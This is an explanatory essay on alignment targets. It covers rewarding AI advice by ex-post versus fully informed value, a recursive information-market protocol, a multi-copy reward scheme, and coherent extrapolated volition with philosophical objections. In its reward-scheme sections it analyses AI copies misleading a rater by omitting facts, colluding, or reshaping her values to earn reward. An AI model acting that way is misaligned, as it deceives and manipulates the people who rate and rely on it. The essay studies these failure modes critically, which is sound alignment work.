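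The following example about a boiler uses the probabilities from their own example. Priya has to say how likely her boiler is to fail this winter. Her utility is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, so it is best for her to report what she believes. She starts at 10 per cent. A heating engineer knows that the boiler makes a knocking noise. Learning this alone would raise her estimate to 40 per cent. He also knows that the noise began when someone fitted a new pump, and with both facts her estimate would be 20 per cent.

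If he mentions only the noise, its ex-post value is

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31.

But the real chance of failure, given everything he knows, is 20 per cent. Its fully informed value is therefore

0.2 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.05.

| What he tells her | Her estimate | Value judged by what he told her | Value judged by both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 | 0 |
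| The noise | 40% | +0.31 | −0.05 |
| The noise and the pump | 20% | +0.04 | +0.04 |

If Priya pays by how useful the advice seems, the engineer earns about seven times as much by leaving out the pump. He tells her nothing false, but she ends up with a worse forecast than if she had never called him. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh compare ln(0.4/0.1) with ln(0.2/0.1), or 1.39 with 0.69, but those are her gains only if the boiler fails. Averaged over both outcomes, as their definition requires, her gains are 0.31 if he leaves out the pump and 0.04 if he mentions it.

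People who rate AI answers are in Priya's position. They score an answer after reading it, using its content and what they already knew, so training on their scores rewards ex-post value.

### Asking about the advice before buying it

Information is hard to sell because a buyer can't judge it without seeing it, and once she has seen it, she has no need to pay. An earlier system called the Information Bazaar avoids this problem by having a language model read the offers for the buyer and pass on only what it buys. But a model that reads about the knocking and has no information about the pump will overvalue the news, just as Priya did.

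The *recursive inspection protocol* lets the program go back to the market before it buys. There it asks whether the fact about the noise is worth having, and another seller can answer by offering the fact about the pump. The program may ask the same about that offer, and so on down to a fixed depth.

Simply repeating the Bazaar at each level doesn't work. Suppose a buyer can eat boiled legumes (the best option), rice (somewhat unhealthy) or raw legumes (poisonous). Two sellers offer the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. When the program repeats the Bazaar to decide which of these facts to buy, a third seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the program uses this third fact only to choose between the other two, the buyer never learns it. The best the program can then do is tell her that legumes are toxic, and she eats rice.

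In the recursive protocol, facts bought at a deeper level stay available for every later decision. After seeing all three offers, the program first decides whether to buy the fact about boiling. It then decides which of the other two to buy, using the fact about boiling if it bought it. Finally, the buyer chooses her dinner using only the facts the program bought, and she eats boiled legumes.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, averaged over the facts that sellers might offer, this protocol does at least as well as any other that follows the same rule about who may see what. They start with any rival protocol and replace its decisions one at a time, beginning with the final choice of dinner. Each replacement is the option with the highest expected utility given exactly the information available at that point in the rival protocol, so the average never falls.

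The theorem doesn't guarantee that the buyer makes the fully informed choice. If nobody offers the fact about the pump, Priya still ends up at 40 per cent. The theorem also compares protocols that receive the same offers, so it doesn't cover how sellers might change their offers if they knew a program would question them. That change could be the protocol's greatest benefit. The researchers built a working server on which people and programs can trade information this way, but they report no experiment on whether its users make better decisions.

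### Rewarding an AI for what people would think if they knew more

A market suits sellers who already have the facts. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different scheme for training an AI, which uses copies of the same model that all know K. One copy gives the human rater some information about a decision. A second may add information about the decision or about whether to believe the first. Copies keep adding information until one expects to earn nothing by speaking. A fixed group of copies could collude, so the scheme sets no limit on their number, and another copy can always expose the collusion.

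The rater then reviews each contribution she has heard, comparing the choice she would have made just before it with the one she would have made just after. Using everything she knows at the end, she estimates how much better she expects the later choice to be. She rewards the copy by that amount, minus a penalty for the resources used to produce the information.

Suppose an AI advises Priya and that information costs nothing. If the first copy mentions only the noise, the second can add the pump. Priya now knows that the real risk is 20 per cent, so the first copy's reward is −0.05. The second earns

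0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.09

for correcting her. The first copy does better by mentioning both facts itself, which earns 0.04 and leaves nothing to correct.

The researchers prove that this pattern holds in general. In the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, each copy does what is best for itself, given how later copies would respond to anything it might say. The first copy gives information that no later copy would gain by adding to, and the others stay silent. If several options meet this condition, the first copy picks the one with the highest ex-post value.

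The scheme can go wrong at that last clause, because the definition calls for the highest fully informed value. The paper gives an example in which each of three facts reverses the choice favoured before it. Say Priya is deciding whether to replace her boiler, and the right choice is worth 1 more to her than the wrong one. She intends to keep it, but the manufacturer has recalled that model, which favours replacing it. The recall applies only to boilers made before a certain date, and hers is newer, which favours keeping it. But hers contains the faulty part anyway, so she should replace it. The first two facts are easy to find, but finding the third requires taking the boiler apart, at a cost of 100.

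Ideally, the advice would mention the recall and stop, since this leads Priya to the right choice for almost nothing. But if the first copy mentions the recall, the second will mention the date, and no copy will spend 100 to win back a benefit of 1. Expecting this, the first copy says nothing, so she keeps a faulty boiler.

In equilibrium, the first copy can also mislead Priya outright. Suppose, in the forecast example, that the effort of finding out about the pump carries a penalty of 0.10. Correcting Priya is worth only 0.09, so the second copy doesn't do it. The first copy can then mention only the noise and receive 0.31 for advice that leaves her worse off than silence. Rebuttals protect the rater only when they take little effort compared with the harm they prevent, and an AI might know many things that take more effort to refute than any single rater's mistake is worth.

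Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh conjecture that the equilibrium falls short of the best possible advice by no more than some measure of the cost of defending the correct information. Both examples are consistent with this. In the forecast example, advice that costs 0.10 to correct does harm of 0.05. In the other example, however, the bound would be 100, although Priya could lose at most 1. Even if proven, the conjecture would therefore be reassuring only for questions where the cost of defending the truth is low.

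### What the definition leaves out

The researchers describe the fully informed choice as what the buyer would do if she were as smart as the AI, but "as well informed" would be more accurate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that standard Bayesian decision theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that a person already knows everything that follows from what she knows. An ideal Bayesian who understood what a prime was would know how many there are below 2^(2^100). Centuries of thought would teach her nothing, so Clara's deliberation has no effect in this model. Real people have to work out what follows from what they know, so an AI that gave them its evidence would often have to give them its reasoning too. *Embedded Agency* uses the example of a clever machine trying to help a toddler. Telling the toddler the interest rates would not reveal what she would want from a pension, because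 she could not work out what they imply.

The definition also holds her underlying values fixed. Learning I changes the probabilities she gives to outcomes, but not how good each outcome would be for her, U. This fits Fred, who wanted the diamond throughout, and Priya, who only wants an accurate forecast.

The Bayesian definition implies that someone with the same information should make the same choice, unless she is indifferent between the options. Keswani and colleagues' participants learned nothing new about the kidney patients between sessions, and Flanagan and colleagues' participants learned nothing new about the rules while they waited, yet in both studies people's answers depended partly on when they gave them. Either these people hadn't finished working out what their values implied, or their values were changing, and the Bayesian definition doesn't account for either possibility.

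A Bayesian also can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. Before the engineer arrives, Priya thinks there is a 1 in 16 chance that he will report a noise, which would raise her estimate to 40 per cent, and a 15 in 16 chance that he won't, which would lower it to 8 per cent. The average, weighted by those chances, is still 10 per cent. If she could predict that an hour with some adviser would make her care more about his cause whatever facts he produced, something other than information would be changing her mind.

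A defender can reply that many apparent changes of value are discoveries. Someone devoted to a campaign may realise that she joined mainly to impress a friend, and lose interest. A modeller can treat this as a new fact about her motives and keep U the same, since she never wanted to give her weekends to a cause for that reason. This description is often right, but it is less convincing for someone who had never considered whether a farm worker should collect other people's garbage, and began to think it mattered after a chatbot brought it up. And if a modeller may call every change a discovery, no evidence could count against the assumption that values are fixed.

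*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the opposite view, that people construct their preferences through interaction as well as revealing them. It warns that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want. The copies of the AI could exploit this. Suppose Priya values a quiet house at 1 and a warm one at 0, and a copy persuades her to reverse those values without telling her any new facts. She then chooses warmth. The conversation gained her 1 by her new values but lost her 1 by her old ones. Because the rater gives the reward at the end, in practice the new values would determine it, and the copy would benefit.

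The formula contains only one U, so it can't determine which set of values should count. But under Christiano's definition, the AI pursues whatever Clara values when she finally writes U, however she came to value it.

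## The proposal of coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) in May 2004. A *superintelligence*, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would predict what everyone alive would want if they had more time to think, had more information, had changed their characters in directions they would choose, and had influenced one another. It would make this prediction without changing anyone, and then act on the wishes that people turned out to share. CEV is broader than the definitions by Christiano and by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, which give one person more time to think and more information, respectively. Yudkowsky set aside how to make an AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, which he thought was the harder problem.

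### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky states the definition as a string of short clauses, which he calls poetic, and then explains each one. "Knew more" covers factual mistakes, such as Fred's about the diamond. "Thought faster" covers poor reasoning. Someone might plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but prefer a simpler method after another week's thought. The clause includes thinking more cleverly as well as for longer.

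The clause "were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred of Steve and that the stated reason is a rationalisation. It might also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes one day to hate nobody. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, then killing Steve isn't part of his volition. The standard is Fred's own idea of a better Fred, so if he were content with his hatred, this clause would not remove it.

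People's views develop through contact with others, which is why Yudkowsky adds "had grown up farther together". The AI has to predict how people would affect one another, rather than who each person would become in isolation, partly for accuracy and partly because some social influences make people kinder. It may leave out influences that people wouldn't want it to include, such as the most appealing trash television.

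The remaining clauses describe how the AI should use the predictions. It should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". If humanity's future depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, the AI should keep the options open and wait. It should also act where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere", meaning that they add up instead of cancelling out. The definition doesn't assume that people's wishes will cohere. In a comment quoted on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition.

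He does offer reasons to expect some agreement. Many disputes come from different beliefs about facts or from poor reasoning, which the first two clauses would correct. Also, two warring groups that hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well, so their wishes reinforce each other.

The last two clauses apply people's wishes to the method itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means the AI first works out which of Fred's desires he would want it to count, and then what those desires favour. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

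### Spread, muddle and distance

An AI could predict some wishes much more reliably than others. Yudkowsky describes the difficulties with three quantities, which he admits are improvised.

*Spread* is unpredictability, as when Maya has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and the AI can't narrow that down. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Maya wouldn't want the banana once she had it but would complain indignantly if she didn't get it. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain her extrapolated volition to her as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

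How much a wish counts depends on these quantities, as well as on how many people share it and how strongly they feel. Yudkowsky therefore rejects simple majority voting. He suggests that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent.

He gives no formula, so the following rule and its numbers are invented for illustration. Let

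weight = share of people × strength × clarity × predictability,

where strength runs from 0 to 10, and clarity and predictability run from 0 to 1. Suppose 60 per cent of people mildly want to drain a lake for housing (strength 2), but are muddled because they would also complain about losing the lake (clarity 0.5). Another 10 per cent strongly and clearly want to keep it (strength 8, clarity 1). If both wishes are fully predictable, draining the lake has a weight of 0.6 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.6 and keeping it has 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so the lake stays. If the majority had a clear wish, its weight would be 1.2. Even then the AI might leave the lake alone, because Yudkowsky thinks it should be easier to counter agreement than to create it.

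He also wants spread, muddle and distance to weaken the case for taking an action faster than they weaken the case for blocking one. His example is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. This may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

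In the invented rule, a wish that everyone shares, with strength 10, clarity 1 and predictability 0.8, has a weight of 8 before adjusting for distance. Suppose each step in distance halves the weight of a call for action but reduces the weight of a veto by only a tenth, and the AI acts on a weight of 3 or more.

| Distance | Fill people's lives with cheesecake | Stop people destroying cheesecakes |
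|---|---|---|
| Short (one step) | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Medium (two steps) | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Long (three steps) | 1.0 | 5.8 |

The AI would then promote cheesecake only if people today would readily agree to it, but would protect cheesecakes at any distance.

The asymmetry makes sense because a mistaken veto of one narrow outcome usually does little harm, since almost every other outcome remains possible, whereas steering humanity into one narrow outcome rules out almost everything else, perhaps including the chance to reverse a mistake. This argument doesn't cover sweeping bans, such as a ban on all new medicines, so Yudkowsky asks for more agreement as the range of forbidden futures gets wider.

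### A procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky uses the term *dynamic* for a procedure that uses knowledge about people to work out their volitions. The programmers would write only the first one, the *initial dynamic*, to find out what people would want in its place. The answer might be a better way of extrapolating volitions, a constitution, a legislative procedure or no AI at all. The programmers therefore don't have to get every detail right, but the initial dynamic must work well enough to answer an extremely complicated question.

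Asking which definition of wisdom people would choose if they were wiser is circular, because the question already requires a definition. The AI can instead start by predicting which definition they would choose if they knew more and thought faster. It can then predict which definition those wiser people would choose, and so on, keeping track of how far the predicted people have moved from people as they are now.

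In *Re: Collective Volition*, a June 2004 mailing list message, Yudkowsky explained that the AI should approximate what extrapolated humanity would decide, which includes more than what humanity would want. People don't have consistent utility functions to copy, and some of their decisions are about how to decide, such as whether to look for the best option or accept a good enough one. An AI with the fixed goal of satisfying people's utility functions might also alter people to make them easier to satisfy. Unlike Clara, whose reflection has to end in a utility function, extrapolated humanity could decide that the AI shouldn't pursue one.

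When spread and muddle make a question too chaotic, the AI must leave it open rather than guess, and should call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. If humanity's volition as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt "must fail visibly and safely". Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything in the required sense, and he forbids programmers to force an answer. They could try another plausible definition of what people want, perhaps up to three in all, but going through sixteen to find a good one would mean something was wrong with their whole approach.

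Yudkowsky also considers appointing a *Last Judge*, who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no. In his view, programmers may switch the AI off but not steer it. Even this check could block a good outcome, because real moral progress can look like a disaster to people who haven't lived through it. For example, an American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have rejected that whole future out of disgust at interracial marriage. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a Last Judge would be necessary.

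The predictions would also have to be accurate. A fully detailed model of a person might be conscious, so the AI might have to use rougher models. Yudkowsky hopes that a population would be easier to predict than an individual, and imagines an AI that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of extrapolated humanity would agree on something. Jang and colleagues' simulated panels were much less accurate than that, and averaging over many people wouldn't remove a bias shared by everyone a model simulates. A superintelligence would presumably predict better, but nobody could check its predictions of what people would think after growing up for another fifty years.

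### Reasons for the proposal

People in the past were confident of moral views that now seem appalling, and people today are probably making similar mistakes. Yudkowsky points out that within living memory black Americans rode at the back of the bus. An AI built to follow its makers' principles could make their mistakes permanent. In his later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he imagines that the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Telling the Greeks to choose their values more carefully wouldn't have helped, because they thought these values were good. They needed a method that could correct errors they didn't know they were making.

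Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) specifies which kinds of change to people's views count as improvements, such as those that come from learning facts or considering more arguments. It wouldn't be enough to have the AI act on whatever people will believe in a thousand years, because its own actions would influence those beliefs. Even if it did nothing, people might try to modify their brains and accidentally make themselves blissful for ever.

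A list of moral principles would also leave things out. Yudkowsky imagines that programmers successfully give an AI ten of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. The AI would ignore the rest, and might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. Extrapolating people's volitions would include all the drives they would want included, without anyone having to list them.

Programmers also have no special right to decide humanity's future. To illustrate this, Yudkowsky imagines members of al-Qaeda who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. They consider what advice they would give an American atheist in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice that he could accept and that might still lead him out of his errors, such as extrapolating what he and the rest of the world would want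 if they knew more. By the same reasoning, they should take this advice themselves. The argument has no force for someone certain of being right, and Yudkowsky applies it only to projects whose members are cautious enough to suspect they are wrong.

If opponents can agree on a method, they have less reason to fight over who builds the AI. Arbital compares them to two physicists whose estimates of an electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's estimate or with a compromise between the two, but both might agree to let the AI work out the mass from evidence. Arbital acknowledges that such an agreement is easiest to reach before anyone knows the answer.

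The parties would also have to agree on whose volitions to extrapolate. Arbital proposes including everyone now alive, even young children and isolated tribes that have never heard of AI, but excluding animals and the dead. If people would want to include others after reflection, their extrapolated volitions could add them later. This boundary is simple, but some people would prefer a different one and might fight over it.

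Yudkowsky considered giving each person an AI that followed only that person's volition. He decided against starting this way because people who begin with a collective decision can later choose to separate, while separate volitions could not change the rules for how they interact. Any mistake in those rules would be permanent. He gives the example of a six-month-old baby, whose mind may contain no aim of becoming an adult. An AI that followed only the baby's volition might turn it into something its parents would barely recognise as human.

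### The warning about friends

In the same essay, Yudkowsky says that in everyday life, nobody should extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. Nor, in Yudkowsky's view, should people believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests.

CEV goes further than this rule allows, because it may act on medium-distance volitions, which people would accept only after long education and argument. Yudkowsky justifies the rule for people on the grounds that they are bad at predicting what others would want and have an evolved tendency to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". An AI might have neither failing. He also thinks that simple obedience can harm someone. In his example, a genie explains that Fred's wish is dangerous, and Fred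 indignantly orders it to stop arguing and obey. In Yudkowsky's view, a designer who gave Fred that genie would have done something close to murder.

This defence works only if the AI is actually free of these failings. A politician sure of his own judgment would also think the rule was meant for other people. Yudkowsky answers that nobody should trust any part of the system until they have seen it work better than they do.

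He also expects CEV to interfere less than this comparison suggests. He thinks extrapolated humanity would choose emergency help and a few background rules that people could learn, and would leave people to run their own lives. Their present decisions would have some influence, and as those decisions came to match their volitions, ordinary voting could take over. Someone who disagreed with the result would have no duty to change her mind, because CEV has no moral authority. He guesses that the successor to the initial dynamic would include a bill of rights, but he refuses to write one himself because he thinks that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. These protections would exist only if extrapolated humanity chose them, and Fred has no guarantee that it would.

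### How the proposal changed

Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky added a passage calling it obsolete. He had confused using CEV to find out what people want to build with using it as a lasting arrangement for people to live under. Weighing everyone's wishes and compromising between them may suit a lasting arrangement, but in an initial dynamic it could make the programmers' first version too hard to replace, because people would have to compromise even on how to stop compromising. He therefore demoted the rules about coherence and influence, including the stronger veto in the cheesecake example, to features the initial dynamic might not contain. He kept them in the text to show he was still working on the problem, and added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

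An older version of LessWrong's wiki entry states that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately. This is misleading, because he called the essay obsolete, and the revised text still recommends CEV as an initial dynamic. The entry's current version, last edited in April 2026, no longer makes the claim.

Other writers presented the idea in more academic terms. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (2010) contrasts CEV with programming an AI to follow a particular ethical theory, and identifies underspecified parts of the proposal. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses CEV as an example of indirect normativity, and compares it with building an AI that does whatever is morally right, or one that follows humanity's CEV only when choosing among morally permissible actions.

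Arbital's version reduces the conditions to three: people know everything the AI knows, consider all the arguments as fast as the AI can, and have perfect self-understanding and better self-control. It has no separate clause about growing up together. The AI would act only where most people, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want the same thing. For example, they would probably agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about the best pizza topping, so the AI would prevent the first and take no action on the second.

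Arbital uses Bostrom's *parliamentary model* to weigh conflicting wishes. In this model, each view has limited influence, which can be concentrated on the decisions that matter most to that view. A small group strongly opposed to cruelty to animals could then prevail over a majority that hardly cared.

Arbital also adds a safeguard in case most people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. The AI would first work out everyone's CEV, then the CEV of those who contributed to the project, which could approve or reject the first result but not edit it. If it rejected the result, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated volition that would disregard everyone else if it had the power. If the contributors' CEV rejected this second version too, the AI would shut down. Although the contributors could only veto results, this would give them more power than anyone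 else, which is in tension with the aim of giving programmers no special say.

Yudkowsky has become much more pessimistic about attempting any version of CEV. In 2004, he proposed that a project should implement it once it had solved the technical problems. Arbital recommends it only for a project's second AI. The first should be a more limited system that carries out particular tasks and removes the immediate danger that someone else will build a destructive AI. Even terms such as "know more" are complicated and depend on values, so developers might first have to build an AI that could learn what people mean by their instructions.

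In *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2022, Yudkowsky argues that CEV is far too difficult for a first attempt because what the AI would have to learn is too strange and complicated to teach it. The main alternative is a *corrigible* AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky thought this looked unworkable too, though less so than CEV.

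Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital entry in 2023, after Thomas Cederborg pointed out that a bargaining rule in Bostrom's parliamentary model could give enormous power to people who genuinely want others to suffer. Yudkowsky agreed and wrote that anyone who could miss this problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He concluded that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't attempt CEV, even with a long time to deliberate. His conclusion casts doubt on using CEV for a second AI as well as for the first.

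## Problems with extrapolating one person's volition

CEV starts from what each person would want under better conditions, so it assumes there is a fact about what that is. The assumption is safe in the case of Fred and the diamond, because Fred only has to learn which box the diamond is in. Yudkowsky's harder cases require more than correcting a false belief. Fred would have to lose his hatred of Steve, and the hunter-gatherer would have to spend years learning things that might change what he cares about. It is less clear that either of them has a single extrapolated volition, or that such a volition should decide what happens to them now.

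Philosophers debated similar ideas long before CEV. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, 2013) traces them to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. A *full-information theory* in this tradition holds that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully understood her options. But informed people have different needs. Someone going to the cinema should look up the film times, but a version of her who knew everything would not want to. Several philosophers therefore ask what the informed version, called an *ideal advisor*, would advise the actual person to do.

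### Whether anyone could be fully informed

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that something is good if a person would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly and vividly pictures every available fact that could affect her desires. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objected that a person can picture the same fact in different ways, with different effects on what she wants. For instance, an operation that 90 per cent of patients survive also kills 10 per cent, and a patient might want it under one description but not the other. Repeating both descriptions vividly doesn't settle which one should determine what counts as her desire.

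Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable because a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. Someone who has spent forty years in a convent can't find out what it is like to grow up as a gambler. The best arrangement Sobel can find is for the advisor to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like having lived it, and suddenly regaining the memories of so many lives might drive her insane.

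Even a sane advisor could give terrible advice. After experiencing such perfection, she might see the actual person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. Her outlook would also change over time, so her advice one year might contradict her advice the next.

Connie Rosati (1995) raised a different problem, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. An advisor who fully understood how a tactless woman's remarks hurt her friends would need empathy. If the woman has none, she may not care what this empathetic advisor wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. Rosati also doubted that such an advisor could exist. To appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one, the advisor would have to change character so completely that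 nothing of her would remain to prefer one life to the other.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, and that we can avoid the difficulty by giving the advisor all the knowledge the actual person is capable of having, rather than all knowledge. This restriction seems reasonable. It leaves out whatever the person could understand only by becoming someone else, but advice that depended on such things was the least likely to persuade her anyway.

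Beaulieu's 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motives. On this view, a tactless woman who wishes she were kinder has a reason of her own to listen to an empathetic advisor. CEV relies on the same idea in extrapolating what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". But a woman who is content to be tactless still has no such reason.

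### Personal CEV

Muehlhauser and Williamson examined whether Sobel's objections also apply to *personal CEV*, the extrapolated volition of one person. They point out that full-information theories try to define what is good for someone, so a single absurd result could refute them. CEV only has to estimate what is good for someone well enough for an AI to work out what kind of superintelligence people should build.

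Muehlhauser and Williamson then consider a version based on Bostrom's parliamentary model. The AI would simulate the person developing from various ages and along various paths, then have some of these versions vote and trade. This gives conflicting advisors a way to reach a decision, and nobody has to live through thousands of lives and forget them. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the members might still decide that the actual person would be better off dead. No member would have experienced all the lives under discussion. And if most possible lives would drive the person mad, a parliament chosen at random could be made up of mad members.

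The parliament also needs rules about who sits in it and how votes count, and different rules would produce different results.

In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky proposed a way to avoid sending anyone through other lives. The AI would build a model of how the person makes decisions, separate her values from her beliefs, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. It would judge each possible life by her present values, not by the desires she would have in that life. Otherwise it would favor giving her heroin, because an addict wants it so badly.

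Yudkowsky suspects that the "better off dead" verdict comes from the human habit of judging things against what one is used to. People typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, and experimenters can exploit such judgments to make people's preferences circular. A procedure for extracting consistent values would have to remove this habit anyway. The advisor would then judge the person's life by its worth to that person rather than as a loss from perfection.

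This is a good answer to Sobel, but only if the AI can separate values from beliefs and habits of judgment, which Yudkowsky admits isn't trivial. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that the AI can't learn how to do this from behaviour alone, and someone would have to decide which habits count as mistakes. For example, a person who judges a new home partly by comparison with her old one may be making an error, or she may care about the old one.

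### Why idealise at all?

If a person's own wants determine what is good for her, it is unclear why the wants she would have in other circumstances should matter more than the ones she has. *Why idealize?* (Enoch, 2005) compares idealizing a person's wants to keeping a watch's battery charged. We have a reason to charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Calm and information could likewise help us to detect value that exists independently of our wants, but someone who thinks that our wants create value can't give this as a reason to prefer the wants we would have if we were calm and informed.

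Sobel replied that one reason to prefer informed wants doesn't depend on independent values. Enoch disputed this in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

In the simplest cases the reason is clear, because telling Fred where the diamond is helps him get what he already wants. But in 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed eight typical cases in which people seem to be wrong about what to value, and thought that basically only one was of this kind: a man wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no feelings. The other cases include a man who would give $10,000 to a malaria charity instead of buying a piano if he more vividly pictured the lives it would save, and a woman who wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. Helping them means deciding which of their attitudes should take priority, and no fact about the piano or the colleague settles that.

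Enoch's question is also a problem for Muehlhauser and Williamson's defence. If CEV is only a way of estimating what is good for someone, there must be something for it to estimate. In Fred's case there is, because he wants the diamond throughout. But if a life is good for the hunter-gatherer only because he would choose it after extrapolation, calling the extrapolation an estimate doesn't excuse its flaws.

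### Circularity in choosing the conditions

Carlsmith calls the view that a person's idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for her *idealizing subjectivism*. It had been roughly his best guess, but he came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard. If a robot's goal is written into its code, a programmer could give it more knowledge and intelligence without changing that goal. But people's values are tangled up with their beliefs and habits, and idealisation is supposed to produce the clear goal they lack. So nobody can test a method of idealisation by checking whether it preserved the person's goal.

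His objection about circularity can be set out in five premises.

1. What is valuable for a person is what she would value after the right kind of idealisation.
2. Brainwashing could make her value almost anything, so something must determine which kinds are right.
3. Facts about the world don't determine this.
4. Her present attitudes don't determine it, because they conflict and may be mistaken.
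5. Her idealised attitudes determine it only if someone has already chosen how to idealise her.

If all five are true, any choice of conditions is either arbitrary or circular.

A defender might reject the third premise and say that full information is a neutral condition, because a fully informed person isn't missing anything about reality. Carlsmith replies by imagining a novel that contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If reading it is part of becoming informed, her idealised self is an egoist who thinks the book helped her see the truth. If it counts as brainwashing, she should avoid reading it. She can know exactly what the book would do to her and still not know which description is right.

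Full information would also require a very strange mind. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. The only explanation it can give his present self is that the result is a bit like happiness. The alternative is a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can already see. He can't tell whether the other version of himself has found something precious or gone wrong.

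The fifth premise is hard to deny. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, because it led her to value paperclips. A person's approval of the method that produced her is therefore almost no evidence for the method. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. If ten copies of her think for a thousand years, someone can still ask why not a hundred copies, or a million years.

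The fourth premise is the weakest, since attitudes that might be mistaken can still be a reasonable place to start. In a reply to Carlsmith, Christiano suggested idealising in small steps, each approved by the person as she was at the step before. Someone who now cares about her family would refuse the first step towards valuing paperclips. The most obvious steps, such as removing the threat of disaster so that she has time to think, are the easiest to agree on. Christiano accepts that these soon run out and that even simple ones involve values. Different series of small, approved steps can also lead the same person to very different values.

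### The same arguments in a different order

Suppose Ines is deciding how much of her savings to leave to charity, with the rest going to her family. She starts at 50 per cent for charity and then considers two arguments. One is that a stranger's child matters as much as her own, so 90 per cent should go to charity. The other is that love means putting particular people first, so only 10 per cent should. Ines follows an invented rule that many people will recognise: she takes an argument seriously only if its conclusion is within 40 points of her present view, and then she moves halfway towards it.

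If she hears the charity argument first, she moves from 50 to 70. The family argument is now 60 points away, so she dismisses it. If she hears the family argument first, she moves to 30 and dismisses the charity argument. The table shows the share she would leave to charity if she kept going over both arguments in the same order.

| Heard first | After one round | After two | After three | Eventually |
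|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity argument | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Family argument | 30% | 20% | 15% | 10% |

Both versions of Ines have heard the same arguments the same number of times. The more they reflect, the more they disagree, and each thinks the argument she rejected was plainly weak.

Order would still matter if an idealised Ines had a more open mind and considered every argument fairly. Suppose she moved halfway towards each argument, however far away it was. Hearing the charity argument first would take her to 70 and then 40, while the other order would take her to 30 and then 60, so the last argument now has the advantage. She could avoid this by hearing both before averaging their conclusions, which gives 50 either way. But someone would have to decide that averaging was the right way to weigh them, and that the two deserved equal weight.

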